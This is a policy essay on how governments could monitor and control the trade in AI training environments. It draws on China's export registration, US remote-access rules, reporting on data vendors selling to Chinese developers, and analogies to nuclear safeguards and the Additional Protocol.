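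The ministry allowed a month for comments on the 40 draft additions, but it also created an interim registration system that began immediately. Companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, and must also register exports already under way. The comment period closed in mid-November, but the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a system, and interprets it as a way to collect evidence before deciding what to license.

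A company has to register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it to someone abroad, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can specify other cases. Ordinary online access to a model is not one of these three cases. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model on a Chinese server gets answers but does not obtain the model's weights. China's approach to online services therefore differs from the new American rule, which makes remote use of a computer subject to licensing.

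The third case, a change of control, responds to Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the programmers did not move.

The draft also lists training data. ChinaTalk groups it with cyber capabilities and minority languages, under controls that seem mainly intended to protect state security. That suggests concern about what the data reveals, which would hardly apply to a simulated office full of invented emails. Whether the controls cover such an office would depend on how the final entry defines training data. A different entry might cover a vendor that also transferred its methods for training a large model.

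### The paperwork that replaces the shipment

In each of these systems, someone has to create a record that an official can check:

| Rule | Who keeps or files the record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use rules | The exporter | The item, the quantity, the recipient, and the end use if known |
| American deemed-export rules | The employer | Whether a foreign specialist needs a licence to see its technology |
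| American remote-access rule | The chip supplier, using information from the data centre | How the data centre checks its customers, and who owns or controls them |
| Exemption for recommender systems | The chip supplier | The customer, the computing power provided, and the checks |
| China's interim registration | The technology exporter | The technology, recipient, user, end use and level of secrecy |

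Some of these records are new, while others use information companies already have. Tang and Tran point out that cloud providers meter customers' usage to bill them, so an investigator can compare a customer's claims with its bills. The provider has a commercial reason to measure usage accurately, whatever the export rules require. An employer's list of who needs a licence has no such independent check unless the company also keeps access logs.

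China's form includes an unusual question about exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to publishing a model openly or sharing code within a group of companies. A licence system built around sales would miss both. But the exporter has to decide whether its own conduct counts, and a company that posts a file online may not think of itself as exporting.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says American suppliers must keep the data centres' customer checks on file. They must also tell recipients in writing that a later change of use may need permission. The written notice gives prosecutors something like the Tennessee officer's warning to Roth, because a data centre that received it could not easily claim it did not know the rule.

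None of the American records has to describe the tasks a model is trained on. A supplier may learn that a data centre's customer is training a model for a Chinese company, but the ownership checks would be the same whether the model was being trained to read medical scans or to run an office. A description of the tasks would be the most useful entry for a tools-only limit, and it is usually in the contract between the developer and its data vendor.

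## What does the trade in training environments let outsiders see?

Contracts between developers and data vendors are private, as are most other records of an order. Outsiders learn about the trade mainly from job advertisements, leaks, employees who talk about their work, and vendors' marketing. In 2026 reporters used such sources to find out which American vendors were selling to Chinese AI developers. Their findings show roughly how visible the trade is when no law gives anyone a reason to hide it.

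### One order from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants its model to handle purchasing for a manufacturing company. The developer orders a simulated office with email, a chat program and purchasing software, along with 400 tasks.

The developer starts by writing a specification, which describes the work the model should learn and how to score it. Both the developer and the vendor have this document, and it is the best record of what the developer wants. According to The Information, a technology news site, a central data team manages deals with vendors at OpenAI, while at some other developers individual researchers or teams make their own. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a market study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe purchasing at Google DeepMind as decentralised. They believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies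 and has built its own platform for dealing with them. An inspector might find every specification in one place at a company with a central data team, but elsewhere would have to ask each team.

The vendor then recruits people who know purchasing. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on these workers, follows an unemployed writer under the pseudonym Katya. A LinkedIn post offering at least $45 an hour led her to Mercor, one of the largest vendors, where an AI interviewed her. To start work, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so it holds files on many people. Коммерсантъ's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, a Russian news report, describes lawsuits over those files. One accuses Mercor of collecting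 interview recordings, biometric data and computer monitoring results and passing them to its partners. Mercor calls the accusations speculative.

Outsiders can see the job advertisements and Reddit threads in which applicants ask how to pass Mercor's interview. *Humans in the machine*, from bianet, quotes one of these threads. But nobody told Katya, a contractor, whose model she was training or what it was for, and her managers called the buyer only "the client". Another contractor spoke to bianet under a false name because her contract has confidentiality clauses.

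The vendor's own files may also be wrong. CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa*, a Czech article based on Forbes reporting, cites former employees who say North Korean operatives used stolen identities to get work at Mercor. Some of the operatives worked on projects for Anthropic and could see what kinds of training data it was collecting. An intelligence service looking for a forbidden project could try to place its own people in the same jobs.

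Several hundred people were writing tasks on Katya's project. For each task, they wrote a question that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. This took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the task. A purchasing task would also need a starting situation, such as an inbox with a disputed invoice. This work leaves the vendor with drafts, reviewers' comments, and records of hours and pay.

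Comparing a vendor's pay records with the customer's bill can expose irregularities. According to CzechCrunch, an employee who managed Mercor's relationship with Anthropic registered his brother and father as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. The scheme came out months later, when somebody noticed that contractors had received more than Anthropic had paid for their work. An inspector could use the same comparison to look for a hidden customer. If a vendor's contractors had logged 10,000 hours and orders from its named customers accounted for only 6,000, the vendor would have to say who the other work was for. The extra hours might be legitimate, because vendors also write tasks before they have a buyer.

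Programmers build the simulated office, and the vendor has the source code and their payroll records. Kourabi and Patel say that environment companies hire overseas developers to copy websites, that a copy often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One person told Barber and Denain that a high-quality copy of a complex program such as Slack costs around $300,000.

Vendors have suppliers too. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend huge amounts on companies' private code, whose history of bugs and fixes they can turn into programming tasks. A company that sells its code knows which vendor bought it, but not which developer will train on it.

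Before delivery, the vendor tests whether the scorer can be cheated and corrects it over many rounds. If no model has solved a task, another person may attempt it without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Somebody must run a model to measure this, which creates another record. If the vendor tested the customer's own model, the scores would show roughly how good that model was at office work.

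Vendors often deliver an environment as a Docker container, a package that holds a program and what it needs to run. The transfer may leave an entry in a server log at either company or at a cloud provider. The customer can then make as many copies as its computers can run. Kourabi and Patel write that some developers can run more than 10,000 at once.

This order might cost about $700,000. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, so 400 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $400,000, and the office would cost another $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A developer that wanted exclusive rights would pay four or five times as much, or roughly $3 million. An inspector who saw the contract would know whether the vendor could sell the same tasks to other companies.

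The developer then trains on the tasks and finds out whether they help. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, or $960,000 for 400 tasks. That is more than the order cost, so a buyer has good reason to be choosy. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data vendors, says that developers have begun to measure what a vendor's data adds to a model and blacklist vendors whose data turns out to be a mess.

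Only the developer has the training logs, but the vendor can infer something about the training from the next order. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. A request for harder purchasing tasks would therefore suggest that the model had mastered the earlier ones. A request for payroll, sales and legal tasks would suggest that the project was broadening, which matters more under a tools-only limit. The developer might not need to buy the simulated office again, because it can reuse the software to train later models.

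### How much money is involved

SemiAnalysis' *the future of meta superintelligence* puts the annualised revenue of the largest vendors, Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake, at more than $1 billion each, and that of three newer ones, Fleet, Mechanize and AfterQuery, at around $100 million each. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The Mercor figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

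Investors expect further growth. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July Mercor was in talks at a $20 billion valuation and had bought Deeptune, an environment company. *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo) reports a $750 million valuation for Fleet.

China has its own vendors. 硅星人 reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise money at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba rumoured to be leading the investment. A record of what a user did in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of office work for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). The price for office work is within the range that Western developers pay for a task.

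Most of these revenue figures cover expert-written examples and grading as well as environments. For environments alone, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. The report does not show what Anthropic actually spent.

The smaller vendors are more of a problem for an inspector. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Supervising the half-dozen largest vendors would cover much of the spending, but a forbidden project could take its order for an office and 400 tasks to a company with 15 employees. Everyone there would notice a new customer that paid $700,000, but they would find it very hard to turn that customer away.

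### What reporters found out about sales to China

In August 2026, Anna Tong of Forbes reported that vendors serving OpenAI and Anthropic were also selling to Chinese developers. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary in the magazine's Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH, says Forbes obtained documents on the trade. It names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as sellers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. Some contracts were for ready-made data sets that vendors can sell to several customers.

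ChinaTalk followed in November with an investigation that found at least nine American vendors working with Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* lists all nine, adding Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible to the four that Forbes named. It says the type of work and the evidence varied by vendor, so the list does not show that all nine sold environments.

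The vendors have said little. *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter article based on the Forbes report, says that Mercor declined to comment and that AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose their customers. In December, however, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which cites a later Forbes story.

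The main claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American vendors | Two data entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, which they said came from Tencent and ByteDance executives | A rough, second-hand estimate that covers all data labelling, not environments alone |
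| Mercor has Chinese customers | Forbes described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, and Mercor's chief executive later confirmed the business | Firm, although the reported share of revenue varies |
| Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba | ChinaTalk gained access to data that showed the sale | Fairly firm, but it depends on one outlet's reading of the data |
| Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai | Kourabi and Patel state it as their belief, and ChinaTalk says Forbes reported it too | Plausible but unconfirmed |
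| AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers | Forbes reported the figure | Unconfirmed by the company |

The $500 million estimate is hard to check against the companies' own figures. Forbes reported that Chinese customers provided about 2 percent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, when its annualized revenue was about $2 billion. That would be roughly $40 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million brings the total to about $90 million, less than a fifth of the estimate. Surge, Turing and the others would have to account for the rest, but their revenue from China is not known.

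Even Mercor's share is uncertain, since its chief executive put it below 1 percent in December. Both numbers could be right if Mercor's other business had grown faster, or if he was counting over a different period.

Marketing pages were weak evidence of who buys training environments. Surge's website advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work", which would appeal to a Chinese buyer but does not identify one. In September Mercor published a guide describing how it trained Qwen, Alibaba's model, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16 to 27 percent. The guide does not show that Mercor was working for Alibaba, because it mentions no purchase and Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models.

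The most informative clue about a buyer's intentions was a request Tencent had prepared for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, which vendors' sales teams encountered at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. An official enforcing a tools-only limit would want to see a list that broad. However, the request does not prove that Tencent bought the data, and ChinaTalk's investigation did not establish that the reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology.

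Reporters were therefore much more successful at identifying the companies than at finding out what they had sold. The environment sold to Alibaba is the best documented, but the public description of it is no more specific than software engineering.

### The argument over restricting the sales

ChinaTalk makes the most detailed case for concern. Developers waste a lot of time on bad environments, and the only sure way to identify one is to train on it. Chinese developers have reportedly avoided that waste by buying the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic. ChinaTalk cites a study in which a model's attempts at tasks took up more than 70 percent of the time in this stage of training. These attempts need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack. Exclusive contracts only partly prevent developers from benefiting from a rival's purchases, because a vendor that makes mistakes on one customer's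 order will avoid them on the next.

Others object that some of the sellers also work for the US government. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) describes a report by Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American free-market nonprofit that wants targeted restrictions on the sales and closer scrutiny of federal contractors that sell to China. Surge has worked for the US Army and Air Force, and Forbes reported that it also supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon labelled a "Chinese military company" in 2025. Tencent disputes the label. Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, has warned vendors that they must stop working for China if they want government contracts.

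Letting each vendor decide whom to sell to has not limited sales. Scale AI gave up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, but its rivals kept selling. The founders of Scale AI and Micro1 have since publicly criticised Mercor's sales, though both companies compete with Mercor and would benefit if it lost customers. Mercor's chief executive denies that the company is helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

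The data consultant Sean Cai, by contrast, told Forbes that restrictions would harm American open-source developers. In his view, only the two or three richest companies could afford to build their own networks of experts. He doesn't explain why an export ban would cut off American customers, but a vendor might not survive losing its Chinese customers. ChinaTalk repeats a report that AfterQuery gets half its revenue from China. If such vendors closed, smaller American developers would have fewer places to buy ready-made tasks.

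Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* argues that American restrictions only strengthen China's determination to become self-reliant. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has an obvious stake in the outcome, but investors' interest in UniPat supports the point. Kourabi and Patel had already reported in January that Chinese investors were trying to build local suppliers that would charge less than Western ones.

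It is also unclear how much difference the environments make. Kourabi and Patel believe that environments from Surge played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But Chinese developers can also use a much cheaper method, training on answers from stronger American models. ChinaTalk acknowledges conflicting evidence about which method matters more. In Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, training on worked examples seems to have contributed more than reinforcement learning.

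Restrictions would therefore probably slow Chinese developers until local vendors caught up. The case for restrictions is strongest for environments that teach a model to find security flaws or design pathogens, where even a short delay could be valuable. It is weaker for environments that teach office tasks, which a broad rule like the one Dagher proposes would also cover.

### What a ban would change

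Vendors did little to hide what they were doing. Surge's chief executive travelled to China to meet the heads of AI companies, and Mercor hired a manager for the region. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers. After a ban, cautious vendors would stop selling, and those that continued would probably avoid conferences, sell through resellers and tell employees as little as possible.

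A ban would also create new ways to detect sales. A government could demand contracts and payroll records, while reporters saw only what people chose to show them. An employee who now regards a Chinese customer as ordinary business might report one if the sale were illegal. We can't tell from the 2026 reports whether these advantages would outweigh the extra secrecy, or how many sales reporters missed, since nine vendors is only a minimum.

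The reports suggest that outsiders are slow to learn about even open trade. Kourabi and Patel published what they believed about Surge's Chinese customers in January 2026. In November, ChinaTalk was still piecing together evidence about Surge from other publications, an anonymous source at a Chinese developer and signs that Tencent might be a customer.

The buyers in these stories were also some of the best-known technology companies in China, and reporters knew to ask about them. A forbidden project might be run by a small, unknown company, or by a team inside a large developer that already bought office tasks for lawful products. That team could train on the tasks its employer already had, and the vendor would see no new customer.

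### A rotor tube and a simulated office

The differences from nuclear trade are easiest to see with one item of each kind, here the rotor tube of a centrifuge and the simulated office with its 400 tasks:

| | Rotor tube | Simulated office and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | A metal or carbon-fibre tube that a customs officer can open a crate and measure | None beyond the computers that store the files |
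| Cost of another copy | More of a scarce material, and more time on a precise machine | Almost nothing |
| Suppliers | Few companies with the right materials and machines | A few large vendors, dozens of small ones, and developers' own staff |
| Lawful buyers | Mainly enrichment plants | Any developer of an office assistant |
| Repeat orders | Thousands of tubes for a plant, then replacements for broken ones | Harder tasks as the model improves, though the software is reusable |
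| Making it without a supplier | Possible for many states, but often slow | Fairly easy for programming tasks, harder where experts must judge the work |

The biggest problem for monitoring is that training environments are easy to copy. Pakistan's large orders for rotor tubes helped to reveal its nuclear programme, but an AI project that wants a simulated office for training needs only one copy, which it could steal. Hackers reportedly took four terabytes of data from Mercor in 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company afterwards.

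Repeat orders make up for some of this. A project that depended on vendors would have to go back to them for harder tasks, and each order would give somebody another chance to notice it. The project could avoid placing these orders by generating its own tasks.

This is already routine for programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection whose makers started with 450,000 proposed code changes from about 30,000 repositories. They removed changes that were unfinished, badly described, or submitted without tests. A language model then wrote instructions for installing each program, and an automatic check confirmed that at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 21,336 usable tasks, about 5 percent of the original set. Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each program by having a model insert new bugs. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model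 on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub.

Office tasks are harder to generate because no automatic test can show, for example, whether a negotiation with a supplier went well. In January 2026 people still wrote most of the scoring criteria for such tasks, although a few companies were trying to have models write them. A researcher at one AI developer also complained to Barber and Denain that most people who use models to build copies of websites produce buggy ones, and that many of the resulting environments are useless.

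That obstacle is shrinking. ChinaTalk now expects vendors' products to lose value quickly, because a developer can eventually have a model such as GPT-6 Astra make an environment for slide presentations instead of buying one. Developers would then mainly need to buy expert judgement, and they can hire experts themselves. OpenAI is building an in-house team for this, and xAI has advertised for tutors since it was founded. A forbidden project that did the same might still have to advertise the jobs.

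## Can a system built to deny technology to others enforce a limit on everyone?

Nuclear export controls began as an agreement among countries with nuclear technology about what they would sell to everyone else. A tools-only limit would apply to every AI developer, including those in the countries that wrote it. A critic could therefore object that export control is the wrong model:

1. Supplier controls work at a border.
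2. They rest on suppliers that already have the technology and agree to withhold it.
3. A tools-only limit would bind the suppliers' own customers, often in the same country.
4. Export control is therefore the wrong way to enforce one.

The premises are mostly right, but the conclusion goes too far if it rules out the whole nuclear system as a model. That system also has rules that apply inside a country. For example, under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, states report what their own factories make.

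### Sales that never cross a border

Two German companies do not need an export licence to trade carbon-fibre tubes with each other in Germany. China's registration scheme for AI technology does not cover sales between two Chinese companies either. American rules on sharing technology within the United States apply only when the recipient is foreign.

This gap matters for training environments because OpenAI and Anthropic can buy them from American vendors. If a secret American project bought its tasks from a vendor in the same city, an export control would not apply.

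Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring licences or reports for domestic sales. Anti-money-laundering rules already make banks check their domestic customers, and a licensing officer would ask much the same questions about a domestic buyer as about a foreign one. Refusing a licence would be harder politically, though, because the buyer might be one of the country's most valuable companies.

### The exemption for India

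Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are buyers as well as sellers. According to the group's own account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), most members lack a self-sufficient fuel cycle and import much of what they need. When they buy, they must give the same assurances as non-members.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do not always agree to withhold technology, either. Their rules require most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India, whose 1974 test led to the group's creation, has never joined the NPT and kept its weapons programme outside safeguards, so it did not qualify. In July 2005 the United States and India issued a joint statement that led the group to consider nuclear trade with India, and in September 2008 the group agreed to exempt it.

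India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, sign an Additional Protocol, follow the group's export guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, members could sell India nuclear goods for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. Members tell one another which sales they approve.

The exemption gave India a reason to open more of its civilian industry to inspectors. But India got access to nuclear trade while keeping its nuclear weapons, whereas other countries had renounced such weapons when they joined the NPT. Imported reactor fuel could also leave more of India's own uranium for bombs.

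In this case, the group could relax its rule only if every member consented, and it did so after the United States decided it wanted closer ties with the buyer. Commercial interests have also weakened restraint, as with the Dutch rotor tubes for Pakistan and the data vendors that kept selling to China after Scale AI gave up its deal.

A law that bound every vendor in a country would at least keep cautious vendors from losing business to domestic rivals. Governments could also tell one another about refused orders, as nuclear suppliers do. Neither measure would stop a government from exempting a favoured developer or its own armed forces. The law could require the government to publish any exemption and its conditions, which would make favouritism easier to challenge.

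### Would the leaders limit themselves?

The five states that the NPT recognised as nuclear powers could keep their weapons while restricting what others bought. Under a tools-only limit, the United States and China would have to stop their own companies from building general agents, so the leading countries would give up the most.

Countries sometimes accept limits on industries in which they are strong. Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium through Urenco and export nuclear technology, but both have renounced nuclear weapons and accept inspections at home.

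The leading AI powers might not follow their example. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He thinks both might accept it if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to take part. A tools-only limit would restrict both countries more than Daley's agreement, which would let them keep developing whatever they liked.

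Daley acknowledges that monitoring cannot make a government want restraint. It can only reduce the risk a government takes when it holds back its own companies and hopes that other governments are doing the same.

The critic is therefore right that export controls alone could not enforce a tools-only limit. Governments would still need the controls to stop vendors from supplying a forbidden project abroad, but they would also need to find out what domestic companies were making and using.

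### How the Additional Protocol works

The IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme. A state that adopts the protocol adds it to its existing safeguards agreement. The process then has five steps:

1. **The state makes a declaration.** It reports its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and its exports of listed equipment. *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, the version for EU states without nuclear weapons, requires the identity and quantity of each exported item and the place where the buyer intends to use it.
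2. **The IAEA compares the declaration with other evidence.** This includes satellite images and information from other states.
3. **Inspectors may ask to visit a declared location.** They normally give 24 hours' notice. They may not check everything in the declaration as a matter of routine.
4. **They may also ask to visit other places.** There they take environmental samples first, and use other methods if the samples do not settle the question. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.
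5. **The IAEA draws a conclusion.** If it is satisfied that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, it can inspect the declared facilities less often.

The duty to declare manufacture matters even if a state lies. If inspectors hear about an undeclared workshop that makes centrifuge rotors, the state's failure to declare it proves little unless the state had to report such workshops. Under the protocol, the omission is itself a violation, and Baker argues that it would strongly suggest other undeclared nuclear work. The US State Department also says, in its analysis of the American protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, that these declarations make the early stages of a weapons programme substantially harder to conceal.

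By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with IAEA safeguards agreements had Additional Protocols in force. Of the 144, 138 had comprehensive agreements covering all their nuclear material. The other six were the five recognised nuclear powers and India. Most governments do not think the NPT requires the protocol, so a state can refuse the protocol and still comply with the treaty.

The protocol's record is good but short. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while applying it. Inspectors used it to sample three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. At least some of the leads came from other governments. Baker considers such tips irreplaceable because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites.

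The agency also cannot force a state to cooperate. Iran later stopped applying the protocol, and by 2026 it was withholding information about facilities it had already declared. In January the IAEA (2026) warned that without declarations and access it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. Iran answered that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

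### What vendors and developers could declare

An equivalent for training environments would cover production as well as sales. The IAEA has published a standard format for Additional Protocol declarations, IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), and an AI regulator could write a similar form:

| What a state declares under the protocol | What an AI company could declare |
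|---|---|
| Manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges | Teams that write tasks or build environments, including a developer's own staff |
| Each export of listed equipment, with the quantity and place of use | Each sale, at home or abroad, with the type and number of tasks, the customer and the model they will train |
| Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | Research on generating tasks automatically |
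| Other buildings on a nuclear site | Other models that the same team is training |

Suppose a developer declares that it is training a bookkeeping assistant on 4,000 tasks from a vendor and 1,000 of its own, but the vendor declares that it sold the developer 6,000 tasks. The regulator would ask about the missing 2,000, which might reflect a late delivery or a clerical error.

Now suppose a former employee says the developer also hired 60 lawyers and sales staff to write tasks, work the developer never declared. Because this broke the rule on declarations, the regulator would have grounds to demand the training logs without proving that the tasks were for a general agent. Monitoring purchases alone would miss this project, since the developer bought nothing.

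According to Baker's study, the negotiators of the older safeguards agreements left out secret facilities partly because they thought a complete fuel cycle was too difficult for most states to build. Iraq's programme later undermined that assumption. A regulator that watched only data vendors would be making a similar assumption that developers would find it too difficult to write their own tasks.

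The declaration form would have to change as developers found new ways to produce tasks. Baker found that the IAEA adopted improvements faster when they needed only a majority vote than when each national legislature had to ratify them. A tools-only law could therefore let the regulator update the form without asking legislators to amend it.

Inspection would be much less effective for AI than for nuclear technology, because a company given a day's notice could delete the relevant files. Companies would therefore have to keep training logs for a fixed period, and the law could treat missing logs as a violation. Baker's lessons for AI concern agreements that governments would verify through specialised chips. He considers data harder to track, so his optimism about chips does not necessarily extend to training tasks.

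### Trade secrets and spying

States worried from the beginning that nuclear inspectors would steal industrial secrets. The standard safeguards agreement, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbids the IAEA to pass on what it learns. Exceptions include sharing information with staff who need it for their work, and publishing information if the board and all the states directly concerned agree. In a 1998 report that Baker quotes, the IAEA said nobody had substantiated any unauthorised disclosure since 1970.

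Nuclear inspectors can also do much of their work without seeing the most valuable secrets. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Training tasks are harder to inspect this way. To judge whether a set of tasks is suited to training a general agent, inspectors would need to see the same content that competitors would most like to copy.

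Daley proposes a standard he calls "filterability", under which the monitoring system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected party can check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. An inspector might read a sample of tasks on the developer's computer and take away only a short finding, such as "four occupations, all related to accounting".

A rival might work out a developer's next product from even a short finding, such as a sudden rise in cybersecurity tasks, combined with the developer's job advertisements. Daley expects AI to make such inferences easier, including from data inspectors collected years before. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

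The risk would be greater if foreign inspectors were involved. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms talks that ended in 1972 because it feared espionage, and accepted them only in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Host countries normally escort inspectors and check their equipment. These precautions work best when the inspectors have a simple physical job, such as counting missiles.

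A simulated office is more like a fermenter than a missile silo, to use a comparison Daley borrows from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A silo has one purpose and is easy to see, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a factory full of unrelated secrets. This is partly why the treaty against biological weapons still has no standing system of international inspection.

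National regulators could therefore examine the tasks and give foreign governments only summaries. That would protect companies better, but it would do little to reassure foreign governments if the regulator's own government was running the forbidden project. They would then need some right to investigate, as the IAEA has, or have to rely on their intelligence services.

### Burdens, and the charge of a cartel

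Most companies that filed declarations would be doing nothing wrong. Nuclear safeguards limit the burden by asking for only the information the IAEA needs, and by allowing fewer inspections once a state has a good record. An AI regulator could similarly visit a developer less often after several years of accurate declarations.

The paperwork should be manageable for small vendors. At least 35 startups sold environments in January 2026, and most had three customers or fewer, which suggests perhaps a hundred business relationships in total. Large developers would have more to report because their own staff write tasks continuously, but they could file a monthly total for each type of work instead of a form for each task.

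Competitiveness is a harder problem. During the NPT negotiations, states without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their power industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed states eased this concern by volunteering their own commercial plants for safeguards. The countries with the leading AI developers could similarly open their own companies' records before asking others to do so.

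Countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also complained that its members seek to deprive them of nuclear technology and impose requirements on them without consultation. The group answers that it exists to prevent proliferation and make peaceful trade easier, and that it has no mechanism for limiting supply. It defends its closed meetings as necessary for frank discussion, and publishes its guidelines once members have agreed on them.

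That answer is reasonable, but outsiders still have no vote. The India exemption made the complaint more persuasive, because insiders had changed the terms for a country that had not joined the NPT.

A tools-only limit would be less open to this charge if it applied to everyone, because the leading countries would be giving up the same technology they denied to others. But if lawmakers let established developers keep the general agents they had already built, smaller companies could say the rule protected their largest competitors, much as states without nuclear weapons complain about the privileges the NPT gives the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes.

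### How much doubt would governments accept?

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to check suspicious events. Daley points out that both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not from technical calculations. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

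Governments still accept a lot of doubt about nuclear programmes. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA reached its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for 75 states in 2025. The evaluation was unfinished for another 63 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements and Additional Protocols. Those 63 are about 46 percent of the two groups combined, almost the same share as in 2021. The agency cannot yet rule out secret activities in those countries, though an unfinished evaluation is not evidence of cheating.

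The IAEA does set numerical targets where it can. Baker reports that it aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared facility. It achieves this partly by measuring a random sample of containers. A regulator could check declared sets of training tasks in the same way. If a share f of a large number of sets is falsely described, and inspectors examine n of them at random,

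chance of finding at least one false description = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one description in 20 were false, inspectors would need to examine 45 data sets for a 90 percent chance of finding a false one, and about 230 if one in 100 were false. Somebody would have to decide whether the extra visits were worthwhile. Sampling would also miss any set that the developer had never declared.

Opponents of a tools-only limit could use that gap to argue that nobody can verify compliance. The debate over a nuclear test ban was similar. A country might have muffled an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and opponents of the ban stressed the assumptions that made this look easiest. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science did not determine how much risk was acceptable.

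Daley fears a cycle in which governments restrict inspectors to prevent spying, others demand more access because they still have doubts, and those demands increase the fear of spying. He suggests that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden, and publish how often the methods fail. To test the monitoring of training tasks, the experts could hide a small general-agent project among lawful ones and see whether inspectors find it from the declarations.

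Such tests should measure speed as well as accuracy. Daley warns that finding a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". A developer could buy tasks, train on them and copy the model before an annual declaration was due. Vendors would therefore have to report a sale before delivering the tasks, and developers would have to declare their own tasks before training on them.
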